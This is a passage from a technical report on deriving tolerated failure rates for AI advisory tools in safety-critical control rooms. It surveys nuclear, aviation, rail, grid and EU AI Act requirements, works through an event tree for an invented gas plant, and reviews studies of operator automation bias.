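The NRC handled bad data through design requirements. The display should check its readings as they arrive, for example by comparing several sensors that measure the same thing, and mark any that fail. Operators should have training and procedures for resolving the conflict. The NRC also allowed a plant to keep running with the display out of service, as long as the rest of the control board let the staff assess safety in time. That condition would suit AI tools too, because it requires a plant to keep a control room that works without them. The NRC wanted the displays to be flexible enough to incorporate "advanced diagnostic concepts" later, but it set no error rate for the diagnoses.

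*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the British nuclear regulator ONR, gives 10^-4 as the lowest probability of failure on demand (PFD) that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. That is the border between safety integrity levels (SIL) 3 and 4, so no single system of this kind on a British nuclear site can effectively claim SIL 4. Where a plant needs several different safety systems for its most important functions and one of them uses a computer, one of the others should work without a computer.

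The guide also has a much looser figure, which may matter more for AI. Without a robust justification, ONR expects a claim of no better than about 0.3 failures per demand, which assumes that the system fails almost one time in three. For safety-related systems that are not safety systems, such as control systems, the corresponding figure is 0.3 failures a year. The gas plant's tool has a rate of one failure in nine years, or 0.11 a year. If it were on a British nuclear site and ONR classed it as safety-related, the plant would have to justify claiming a rate that low. Under HSE's rule for process plants, the same tool with the same limit falls just outside the safety-related category.

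ONR also warns its inspectors about plants that combine several weak systems. A plant could claim a tenfold reduction each for its alarm software, display and advisory tool, and so claim a thousandfold reduction without having one strong system. Software flaws could also make all three fail together. The guide therefore limits the combined claim for such systems to about tenfold in any one accident sequence. This limit would apply directly to an advisory tool.

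To justify a better figure, a plant has to show that the developers worked to a high standard from the specification to the finished system, and a team independent of the supplier has to examine the result thoroughly. ONR highly recommends statistical testing but wants the argument for the software to rest mainly on other methods. Its failure probabilities are conservative estimates with 95 to 99% confidence, so the 95% in the gas plant's sample criterion is at the lower end of normal nuclear practice.

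Unlike these figures, the NRC's benchmark of one core damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation applies to the plant as a whole. It covers every cause, including broken pipes, fires and power cuts, so an advisory tool could use up only a small part of it.

### Air traffic, railways and grids

ESARR 4, a requirement from the European air navigation organisation Eurocontrol, once set a single limit for Europe on accidents to which air traffic management directly contributed. The limit was 1.55 × 10^-8 accidents per flight hour of commercial aircraft, or one in about 65 million flight hours. In a region with 20 million flight hours a year, that would allow about one such accident every three years.

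This figure applied to the whole service, including controllers, procedures, radar, radios and software. Before testing a conflict-warning program against it, a developer had to decide what share of the accidents that program would be allowed to cause.

EU Regulation 2017/373, which has governed air traffic services since 2020, does not set a single failure rate. Each provider must set its own safety criteria when it changes its systems. A criterion can be a level of risk or another measure related to risk, as long as it is specific and verifiable. A centre that introduces an AI tool for ordering arrivals could, for instance, count how often two aircraft come closer than the permitted distance. This happens far more often than collisions, so the centre would find out much sooner if the tool reduced safety.

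Air traffic controllers already use an advisory tool that has its own requirements, the short-term conflict alert. Eurocontrol's specification requires it to warn of conflicts that matter operationally and to keep nuisance alerts to "an effective minimum". That minimum depends on the local airspace and on how controllers respond, so each centre has to work out its own number. The specification also requires centres to ignore the alert when they calculate how many aircraft a sector can handle, so that controllers can manage the traffic even if the alert fails. A plant could do the same by not treating a new tool as a reason to cut control-room staff.

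EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to extend the provisions to particular fields of aviation. The 2025 proposal concerns software that assists people or shares tasks with them, such as a controller's advisory tool. EASA generally asks for more evidence where a failure would be more serious, but the tolerated failure rate for a particular tool would still have to come from the safety assessment of the service that uses it.

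EU railways have the strictest figures. Under the common safety method for risk assessment, engineers do not have to reduce a risk further once they show that the failure behind it is rare enough. If the failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths, the target is 10^-9 per operating hour, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous operation. If it could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the target is 10^-7 per hour, or about once in 1,100 years.

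These targets are for the design of electronic technical systems, and the regulation rules out using them as overall targets for a country's railway. Most advisory tools also fall outside them because of the word "directly". A tool that recommends which train should go first through a junction can cause delays, but a bad recommendation should not cause a collision, because the interlocking equipment prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. The 10^-9 target therefore applies to the interlocking. But when the signalling has broken down and a signaller authorises trains by voice to pass signals at danger, there may be no automatic system to prevent bad advice from causing an accident. The railway should either exclude this situation from the tool's operating envelope or set a much stricter limit for it.

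The best-known reliability figure for electricity grids applies to the power supply. North American planners commonly aim for enough generating capacity that a shortage occurs on no more than one day in ten years. This figure does not measure whether an operator's software gives good advice during routine operation.

The rules for grid control rooms cover the quality of the analysis but don't set a failure rate. The mandatory standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least once every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a line or generator failed. Outage-screening software does this work. A separate standard, TOP-010, requires transmission operators to have criteria for judging the quality of that analysis, a way to show the quality to the control-room operator, and a procedure for dealing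 with poor results.

The same standard requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has stopped working. FirstEnergy's control room lacked such a warning on the day of the 2003 blackout. These requirements apply directly to the operator's tools, but each company chooses its own criteria. A company should not choose 1 in 90 just because a gas plant did. At one assessment every 30 minutes, a tool that failed that often would produce about 195 bad analyses a year. NERC has also published a paper on AI in real-time operations, but unlike its standards, the paper is not binding.

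### Rules and guidance written for AI

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to set a tolerated failure rate. Article 9(8) requires developers to test high-risk AI systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. This requirement applies to the tool itself, and developers can't choose the limit after seeing the results. The Act gives no figure, so the developer has to choose the threshold and be able to defend it. Article 15 adds that the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it, so a buyer can compare that accuracy with the plant's own criterion.

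The Act lists AI control-room tools as high-risk when they serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

Outage-screening software for a grid would probably qualify, because a missed case could lead to a dangerous blackout. The gas plant's diagnosis tool would probably qualify too, if the plant is in the EU and counts as part of the gas supply. A program that searches old maintenance records would probably not qualify.

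A supplier could still object that advice protects nobody directly, whereas the Act's recitals describe the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people. The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the supplier has to document why. This exemption would be hard to defend for a tool that identifies the fault in an alarm flood, since its purpose is to influence what the operator does next.

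The list does not include railways or air traffic control. Separate legislation covers them, and its drafters must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The duties for listed systems now apply from December 2027, postponed from August 2026. A plant that buys a tool before then can still ask for the contract to include the test thresholds.

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that describes how AI could be used in and around safety functions but sets no requirements. They have since been drafting a follow-up, TS 22440. This is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard and is used when a subject is still developing. A plant cannot expect either document to supply the failure rate for its tool.

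Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, commissioned a review of AI risks from the assurance company DNV. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) reported that no standard or guideline yet existed specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry, and recommended that companies write one together. Havtil's regulations mostly state the result a company must achieve and point to standards as one way to achieve it. Without a standard, each company has to show in its own way that its use of AI achieves the required result.

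In their review, Markussen and colleagues use "safety-related" more broadly than HSE does. They include advisory software along with control and shutdown systems, because wrong information can lead to a wrong decision and then an accident. They would still rely mainly on barriers, such as an independent system that shuts the process down. They expect AI to be used in advisory and control functions well before safety functions, because the standards for safety functions require so much proof.

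They also point out that software errors do not always set off an alarm, so a human barrier works only if someone notices the error. A person can check the advice against the plant's instruments, but bad data may corrupt both.

At the Norwegian oil company Equinor, a human-factors adviser has gone as far as writing test criteria for control-room AI. Ringstad, in *AI, HF and TQ*, slides from 2024 on human factors and technology qualification, lists four:

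- The AI is based on a reliable and valid model of the production facility.
- It improves the operators' decision making.
- Its display supports the operators' work and fits into a standard Equinor control room.
- Equinor has a description of how to maintain it over its life.

None of the four requirements includes a failure rate. The requirement to improve decisions comes closest, because a tester could compare operators' decisions with and without the tool. But a tool could raise the share of correct decisions from 70% to 80% and still be far too unreliable to meet the plant's accident limit.

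Ringstad advises companies to write explicit acceptance criteria, including operational limits, and then test the technology under conditions as close as possible to real use. The four criteria would need numbers to satisfy that advice.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States say in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They add that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe, because such systems have far too many internal states. The document is neither a requirement nor guidance, but a plant that brings its test results to one of these regulators may hear the same objections.

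One example from CNSC, ONR and NRC is a control-room aid for reactor operators. No standard covers such an aid specifically, so they think a regulator could reasonably expect the plant to collect the standards that partly apply, such as those for control rooms and for software, and look for gaps. The plant would then address the remaining risk, for instance by adding a conventional system that prevents harm when the AI fails.

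The regulators also sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. In principle, a tool that only advises ranks as safer, because someone can check its output before acting. But if the operator has no time to check a diagnosis, the tool may be closer to the regulators' most demanding category, in which the AI must work properly or another system must contain its failure.

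The regulators' doubts apply most strongly to very low failure rates and to situations that nobody thought to test. They apply less to a modest limit such as 1 in 90, because testers can measure how often a tool fails on a defined set of upsets. The result is meaningful as long as the plant's real upsets resemble those in the test. Such a test cannot show that the tool is safe in every condition, so the gas plant still depends on its shutdown system. CNSC, ONR and NRC likewise recommend simpler and better understood equipment to limit the effects of an AI failure.

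## Deriving the tool's tolerated failure rate from the plant's risk limit

A plant that cannot copy a failure rate from another industry can calculate one from its own limit on accident risk. Engineers trace how wrong advice could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step, and work out how often the tool can be wrong without the plant exceeding its limit. For the invented gas plant, this calculation gives the failure rate of 1 in 90 used in the sample criterion.

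Bye expects nuclear plants to keep using this kind of analysis to work out what can go wrong with AI, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

### From the accident limit to the failure rate

The gas plant's owners accept at most 10^-5 major accidents a year from wrong advice. To work out how often the tool can be wrong within that limit, their engineers draw an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches wherever the next step could go well or badly. This tree starts with a wrong diagnosis by the tool during an upset, then branches on whether the operator follows the advice, whether the wrong action leads to a dangerous state, and whether the shutdown system works.

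| What happens after wrong advice | Calculation | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The operator rejects it | 0.7 | 70% |
| The operator follows it, with no serious effect | 0.3 × 0.9 | 27% |
| The plant reaches a dangerous state and the shutdown system works | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.997 | 2.991% |
| The plant reaches a dangerous state and the shutdown system fails | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.003 | 0.009% |

Only the last branch ends in a major accident. With 10 upsets a year, and *p* as the share of them in which the tool gives wrong advice, the limit is:

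10 × *p* × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.003 ≤ 10^-5

The known figures on the left multiply to 0.0009, so *p* can be at most 0.011, or 1.1%. The owners round this down to 1%. At that rate, the tool would give wrong advice about once in 10 years, the operator would act on it once in 33 years, and the plant would reach a dangerous state once in 333 years. A major accident would occur about once in 111,000 years.

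Each figure needs its own evidence. The alarm log shows how many upsets the plant has. Process engineers can estimate how often a wrong action is dangerous by carrying out wrong procedures on a simulator. The shutdown system's design data and test records support its PFD. The operator's 0.3 is the hardest to justify and needs experiments with people.

Process engineers use a similar calculation, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), to decide how reliable a safety system must be. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examines the use of LOPA for fuel tanks after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005, which led investigators to call for commonly agreed methods.

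The calculation can also assume that the tool always fails. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the US industry's trade association, does this for digital safety systems. Engineers assume that the new system fails completely and use the plant's risk model to calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. If the increase is more than one instance of core damage per 1,000 years, they must change the design. Smaller increases fall into four bands, with less strict precautions for the lower bands.

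The draft doesn't cover AI, and its bands apply to core damage, so the gas plant cannot copy them. But the method is useful for a tool whose failure rate nobody knows yet. If the gas plant's tool were wrong in every upset, it would cause 9 × 10^-4 accidents a year, which is 90 times the limit. The owners therefore know before any testing that they need a 90-fold reduction.

### Which figures matter most

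The calculation is a multiplication, so if one figure is wrong by a factor of two, the answer is too. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Highest tolerated failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% (1 in 90) |
| 20 upsets a year instead of 10 | 0.56% (1 in 180) |
| The operator always follows wrong advice | 0.33% (1 in 300) |
| The shutdown system's PFD is 0.01 instead of 0.003 | 0.33% (1 in 300) |
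| A wrong action always leads to a dangerous state | 0.11% (1 in 900) |
| The plant cannot count on the shutdown system | 0.003% (1 in 30,000) |

The shutdown system has by far the largest effect on the tolerated failure rate. Without it, the plant's risk limit would allow the tool to give wrong advice only once in 3,000 years, a limit that is probably too strict to confirm by testing.

The operator's probability of following wrong advice matters much less, although it is the least certain figure. If its true value is between 0.1 and 0.9, the tool's limit is between 3.3% and 0.37%. Rounding 1.1% down to 1% adds almost no margin for that uncertainty. A plant with weak evidence should use 0.37%, and can relax the limit later if experiments support a lower probability.

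The accident limit in this example covers wrong advice only. If the owners wanted the same 10^-5 to cover late and missing advice as well, they would have to divide it. Giving half of it to wrong advice would halve the tool's limit to 0.56%, and the other failures would need their own event trees.

### Dependence between the tool, the operator and the protection

Multiplying the probabilities in the tree is valid only if each one is conditional on the failures before it. For the shutdown system, this means using the probability that it fails in upsets where the tool is wrong and the operator has believed it. This probability may be much higher than the system's failure rate in routine tests.

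The tool and the operator can both struggle with the same upsets. Suppose 1 upset in 10 at the gas plant is hard to diagnose. The tool is wrong in 9.1% of the hard upsets and 0.1% of the easy ones, which averages 1%. The operator would follow wrong advice with probability 0.75 in a hard upset and 0.25 in an easy one, which averages 0.3. Both averages match the original example, yet the accident rate is about 2.1 × 10^-5 a year, twice the limit. Most of the tool's errors now occur in hard upsets, when the operator is least able to notice them, so the tree should use 0.7 instead of 0.3 for the probability that the operator follows wrong advice. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by showing operators errors that the tool has really made, in the proportions in which it makes them.

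Shared equipment can lower the tool's limit even more. Suppose 1 in 100 wrong diagnoses comes from a faulty pressure sensor that the shutdown system also relies on, so that the system fails in those cases. The system's average PFD after wrong advice rises from 0.003 to 0.013, and the tool's limit falls from 1 in 90 to about 1 in 390. If the operator also checks the advice against a screen that shows the same false pressure, and so always follows the advice in those cases, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,100.

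The tool's own recommendations can also disable the protection. If it recommends bypassing a shutdown signal that looks false, analysts cannot count on the shutdown system in that branch of the tree. The simplest solution is to exclude every procedure that includes a bypass from the list of procedures the tool can recommend.

To find such links, engineers can use a step from the Nuclear Energy Institute draft, which defines a common-cause failure as several systems losing their function for the same reason. The draft groups digital components into "relationship sets" according to what they share, such as linked functions, data, a location or a maintenance procedure. At the gas plant, engineers would make separate lists of the sensors, networks, power supplies and maintenance crews that support the tool, the operator's screens and the shutdown system. Anything on more than one list is a possible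 common cause.

They can then simulate the failure of each shared item during an upset and watch all three together. A sensor that reads too low is a better test than a dead one, because a false but plausible reading is less likely to trigger an alarm. If a fault misleads the tool and stops the shutdown system, the plant can fit a separate sensor or recalculate the tool's limit with a higher PFD. A separate sensor is often the better choice, since proving that a trained model is ten times more reliable may be impossible.

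Engineers usually assume that failures are independent unless they find a link. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) instead treats AI as a dependent failure mode and proposes a parallel "Guardian Angel", a conventional system with predictable behaviour that takes over when the risk rises. The gas plant's shutdown system already has this role if it does not rely on the tool's data.

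### Equinor's place for AI among the barriers

In the oil and gas industry, a barrier is a measure that prevents or limits an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) describes how Equinor could fit AI into its existing barrier system. Technical barrier elements are equipment, such as shutdown valves, and operational barrier elements are safety-critical tasks that people perform.

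In their scheme, AI can itself be a technical barrier element, for example if it shuts down equipment. It can also affect how well other barriers work, by monitoring the condition of technical ones or by helping operators with safety-critical tasks. Their example of such help is a tool that diagnoses a facility's state during an alarm flood, which is almost exactly what the gas plant's tool does.

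Under this scheme, the gas plant's tool would count as an influence on the operator's task rather than a separate barrier. That fits the event tree, where no credit is given for good advice. A supplier who added the tool to the tree as another layer of protection would be counting the operator's task twice, because the advice works only if the operator acts on it.

Ringstad and colleagues want technical barriers to be independent of other systems as far as practicable. They also criticise the practice of testing an AI model in isolation and relying on human oversight as the last barrier. Because data from incidents is much scarcer than data from normal operation, a model may do worst in the situations for which the plant has barriers. The scheme gives no failure rates, and they acknowledge that practical tools for applying it still need work. For now, it is mainly useful for showing where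 the AI tool belongs in the event tree.

### Three ways to justify a tool that sometimes fails

The British consultancy Adelard reached a similar view in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the nuclear regulator ONR. Adelard concludes that nobody can yet show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology, so the argument for using them has to rest mainly on the system around them. It sets out three claims that a plant can make, and the plant may need different ones for different hazards.

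**The plant can tolerate the failure.** This claim means that no output of the AI, however wrong, could cause a hazard. If it holds, safety sets no limit on the failure rate. The tool must still be good enough to justify having it because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator with safe limits on its output would also pass. The claim is difficult to support for advisory tools, since even a diagnostic log can influence what an operator does. At the gas plant, it could hold only for a much more limited tool, such as one that suggests the order in which to read a set of gauges, and only if a bad order could not cause a harmful delay.

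**Other parts of the system prevent the hazard.** The gas plant makes this claim, which requires the failure rate from the event tree. The tool may fail more often if the other parts are stronger, but the plant has to prove how strong they are. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI*, likewise argue that AI can sometimes be used safely even if it is not itself safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think attention has wrongly shifted from the safe use of AI to safe AI.

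Software that monitors the tool could be one of those other parts. The ONR report describes monitors that check whether the inputs are within the intended range, the model shows signs of uncertainty, and the output stays within safe bounds. Adelard warns against relying heavily on current methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and says that nobody should use a model's confidence value as a probability in reliability calculations. So if the gas plant's tool gives a confidence value of 99%, the engineers should not enter 0.01 in the event tree as its probability of failure. A simple rule that blocks any recommendation to open a particular valve is easier to credit in the calculation, because engineers can test it separately.

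**The benefit outweighs the risk.** On this argument, the plant accepts that the AI could cause some accidents because it prevents more serious ones. The argument doesn't set a fixed failure rate. The plant has to estimate, with evidence, both the accidents the tool would cause and those it would prevent. Adelard doubts that a small benefit in some situations would be enough, particularly if the AI also introduces new kinds of failure.

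One use that Adelard considers promising is an independent check. The operator makes a decision, the AI raises an alert if its own answer differs, and the operator still has the final say. This should reduce the risk that operators copy a wrong diagnosis, but they may become careless if they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

### When each criterion misleads

The gas plant's limit of 10^-5 is absolute, because it does not depend on how well the operators do without the tool. That makes it easy to check, but using it can mean rejecting a tool that would make the plant safer.

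Suppose the plant's operators, working alone, take a wrong action in 10% of upsets, in line with HSE's typical figure. With the same probabilities for a dangerous state and a failed shutdown, their mistakes would cause 3 × 10^-4 accidents a year. A new tool gives wrong advice in 2% of upsets, so it causes 1.8 × 10^-5 accidents a year, which exceeds the absolute limit. But if its good advice cuts the operators' own mistakes from 10% to 4% of upsets, it prevents 1.8 × 10^-4 accidents a year, ten times as many as it causes.

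This tool would meet the comparative criterion "no worse than the unaided operator", but so would far worse ones. If operators made no mistakes of their own with the tool, it could be wrong in up to 33% of upsets before wrong actions became as common as they were without it. The criterion is therefore too lenient where unaided operators perform poorly.

The comparative criterion is stricter where operators are already very good. If they mishandle only 1 routine compressor trip in 1,000, a tool that is wrong in 1% of these trips could make them act wrongly three times as often as before, yet still meet the absolute limit. A comparison would show this harm, as long as the testers compare the operator alone with the operator and tool together. Ringstad and colleagues note that choosing the benchmark is itself a problem, since one could also assess the model alone.

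An overall comparison can also hide a change in the type of error. According to the ONR report, an AI is unlikely to outperform the existing solution on every input. A tool might prevent many small mistakes but add a few dangerous ones, and a simple error count would still show an improvement. If operators lose their diagnostic skills after years with the tool, the baseline also falls, and a new comparison with unaided operators will be easier to pass than the first one.

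Under British law, a plant that meets an absolute risk limit must still reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It has to adopt a further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

In the invented example, suppose a major accident would cost £100 million, including a value for deaths and injuries. Halving the tool's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would prevent 4.5 × 10^-6 accidents a year, which is worth £450 a year, or £9,000 over 20 years. If a change to the display could achieve this for £5,000, the plant should make it, even though the tool already meets its limit. If the same improvement required £1 million of retraining and testing, the owners could reasonably argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

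ALARP is misleading when a plant uses it alone. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, point out that even a relatively high risk can be ALARP if no reasonable measure would reduce it further, so they also require the risk to be tolerable. Suppose the gas plant had no dependable shutdown system and a tool that was wrong in 1% of upsets. Wrong advice would cause a major accident about once in 333 years, 300 times as often as the plant's limit allows. Even if the developer could not improve the model at a reasonable cost, the owners would still have to consider other measures, including a better shutdown system or no tool at all.

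Most plants should use the absolute limit as the pass mark, compare operators with and without the tool to check that it helps, and then apply ALARP to any remaining improvements. If a tool fails the absolute limit but appears to prevent far more accidents than it causes, the owners can argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, but they should do so openly and keep the original limit on record.

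### If the AI can also take control

An advisory tool leaves the operator in charge, but a later version might carry out the procedure itself and return control to the operator when it meets a problem. Mascherona and colleagues, of the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, argue that the essential criterion for such automation is whether the risk during the transfer of control is acceptable. For example, at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod led to a rapid rise in reactor power within about 40 seconds.

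Their proposal has four steps:

1. Identify what could make a transfer fail in the particular plant, such as a late request from the machine or an operator who does not yet understand the situation.
2. Apply established good practice to those causes.
3. Add safety margins and further layers of protection, because the list of causes will be incomplete.
4. Where necessary, calculate the risk and compare it with a numerical limit.

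The proposal applies to systems that share control with people or run the plant under human supervision. Mascherona and colleagues place decision support at a lower level of automation, which involves no transfer of control. They give no numerical limit and have not yet tried the method on a real case.

The gas plant's event tree shows why transfers of control would need their own limit. Suppose an upgraded tool hands control back to the operator once a year, the operator takes over too late 1 time in 10, and a late takeover leads to a dangerous state 1 time in 10. Even if every diagnosis were correct, failed transfers would cause 3 × 10^-5 accidents a year with the same shutdown system, three times the owners' limit for wrong advice.

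## How much credit to give the operator's own check

The gas plant's limit of 1.1% depends on the operator following wrong advice only 3 times in 10. If he follows it 9 times in 10, the limit falls to 0.37%. No handbook gives the right figure for how often operators follow wrong advice, because it depends on how convincing the errors are, what the operator's other screens show, how much time he has, and how often the tool has been right before. The plant has to measure this rate with its own operators and tool.

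### The error rate of the operator and tool together

An operator can follow wrong advice, but he can also reject right advice. If *p* is the tool's failure rate, *h* the chance that he follows wrong advice and *r* the chance that he rejects right advice, the two together act wrongly at this rate:

joint error = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

With *p* = 0.01, *h* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.01, the joint error is 0.003 + 0.0099, or about 1.3%. If an operator without the tool would act wrongly in 5% of upsets, half of HSE's typical figure of 1 in 10, the tool would prevent about three quarters of those wrong actions.

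The formula assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice then acts correctly. If he acts wrongly in 5% of those cases, the joint error rises by only 0.035 percentage points. The increase would be larger if the tool's errors occurred mostly during upsets that the operator also finds difficult.

The table shows how the result changes with the operator's behaviour when the tool is wrong on 1% of demands.

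| Operator's behaviour | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Joint error | Major accidents a year from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most errors (*h* = 0.3, *r* = 0.01) | 0.30% | 0.99% | 1.29% | 0.9 × 10^-5 |
| Rarely catches an error (*h* = 0.9, *r* = 0.01) | 0.90% | 0.99% | 1.89% | 2.7 × 10^-5 |
| Always follows the tool (*h* = 1, *r* = 0) | 1.00% | 0% | 1.00% | 3.0 × 10^-5 |

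Between the first two rows, the joint error rises by less than half and is still far below 5%, but accidents from wrong advice triple and exceed the owners' limit of 10^-5. A plant that reports only the joint error could miss this, so it should report *h* separately.

In the last row, the operator who never checks has the lowest joint error, which is a problem for anyone who thinks of the operator as a safeguard. With these figures, checking reduces joint error only if the operator rejects correct advice less than about once in 140 times. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the same pattern in experiments, where people with a very reliable aid do better than they would alone but worse than if they had always followed it.

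That is a weak argument for telling operators to trust the tool blindly, because following wrong advice can bring the plant closer to danger, while rejecting right advice may cause a delay of only a few minutes. But training operators to doubt everything could also do harm, and the only way to find out is to measure *r* as well as *h*.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead an operator to make two kinds of mistake. He makes an error of commission when he follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence on his other screens, and an error of omission when he does nothing because the tool gave no warning. Stein (2026) reviews the evidence on both in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on using AI to review nuclear safety documents. The evidence comes mainly from medicine and aviation.

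In studies of clinical decision aids, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11% of cases after seeing the software's advice. The gas plant's figure of 0.3 is much higher, but the two may not be comparable. If the percentage counts every case, including those with good advice, it understates *h*. For example, if the advice were wrong in 1 case in 5, an overall rate of 6% would mean that clinicians gave up a right answer in 30% of the cases with wrong advice.

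In another experiment that Stein cites, clinicians diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice without explanations. A supplier who adds an explanation panel to a control-room tool therefore needs to show that the panel helps operators catch errors.

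Asking operators what they would do is no substitute for testing what they do. Pilots in one research programme had said that a false automated alert would not lead them to shut down an engine, but they shut one down in the simulator. Experts are generally less prone to automation bias than novices, but they are not immune.

A second person may not help much either. In experiments, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities the automation failed to flag. The gas plant's engineers therefore cannot assume that the probability of two operators both following wrong advice is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Both operators see the same advice on the same screens, and each may think the other has checked it.

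Doctors and pilots are imperfect stand-ins for plant operators. The clinicians in the written-case experiment had none of the usual time pressure, which should have made errors easier to catch. But a plant operator has gauges and trends that may contradict a wrong diagnosis within a minute or two.

### Experiments in simulated control rooms

The closest experiments to the gas plant come from CISC (Collaborative Intelligence for Safety Critical Systems), an EU-funded research network. Its researchers used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups of 23. The first group had an ordinary alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out less important alarms. The third group had the filtered alarms and procedures on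 the screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had the same setup as the third plus an AI adviser.

The participants dealt with three upsets. The first two were failures of a storage tank's pressure control, without an alarm flood. In the third, an alarm flood accompanied a cooling failure, and for 18 minutes the participants had to keep the reactor from overheating.

The researchers analysed data from 87 of the participants. Alarm filtering significantly reduced errors in the alarm flood but not in the two simpler upsets. On-screen procedures sped up responses in the simplest upset. A plant that tested only the simple upsets would have concluded that alarm filtering did not reduce errors, so plants need separate results for each kind of upset.

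*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) studied an AI adviser on a formaldehyde plant simulator. The adviser detected process deviations and recommended actions, with specific values to set. Among 47 participants, those who had it performed significantly better and reported a lower workload. The abstract reports that their awareness of the plant also increased, but the introduction warns that the adviser may reduce awareness and may lead people to rely on it too much.

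Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a tool that closely resembles the gas plant's. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students software that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The software reduced errors and decision time by 25% each and raised decision accuracy by 18%.

Simulator sessions could also help develop software that detects when operators are too busy to check advice. Amazu and colleagues report that Braarud used speech, alarms and screen activity from the simulated control room at Halden, Norway, to estimate operators' mental workload. But the best models classified workload correctly only 61% of the time for crew data, and 72% on average when trained on a single operator. That is too inaccurate to justify any credit for the operator's check.

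Comparing people with and without a tool shows how much good advice helps, but it cannot provide a value for *h* unless some of the advice is wrong. Students also lack an operator's years of experience, which might help him recognise a bad diagnosis, and have not used the tool successfully for years, which might make him stop looking for one. There is even less evidence for language models. Yamani and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI, and concluded that researchers had yet to study trust in language models under the particular risks of nuclear operation.

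### The 70% threshold

A widely quoted rule holds that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time can be worse than none. It comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 experiments and gave each a score from −2 to 2, depending on whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63 to 77%.

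An aid can make people perform worse because they keep using it when they shouldn't. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but below about 75% they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis more strictly. They dropped experiments without a proper baseline, added three others and measured the size of each effect instead of only its statistical significance. They estimated the threshold at 65% from 34 comparisons in 12 experiments. This is close to the original figure, but the interval is much wider, at 39 to 72%. Only two of the 12 experiments found that an aid made people perform worse, and the data would give no threshold without them. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

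The percentage also depends on what the testers count. Rein and colleagues applied their result to the FAA's Conflict Probe, which warns controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft are due to come too close. The software's reliability was above the top of the interval when they counted a large number of harmless encounters in which it had correctly given no warning, but below the bottom when they left these out. The same software could appear either helpful or harmful, so a plant that uses such a figure has to decide in advance which quiet periods to include in the test.

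Even a firm threshold of 70% would be no use as an acceptance criterion for the gas plant, because a tool that gave wrong advice in 30% of upsets would cause 27 times as many accidents as the owners allow.

### Why operators check a reliable tool less

The more reliable a tool becomes, the less its users check it. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments on automated alarms. People were more likely to act on an alarm without checking it when a larger share of the alarms was true, and more likely to rely on silence when it more often meant that nothing was wrong. They looked at the underlying information more often when the automation performed worse.

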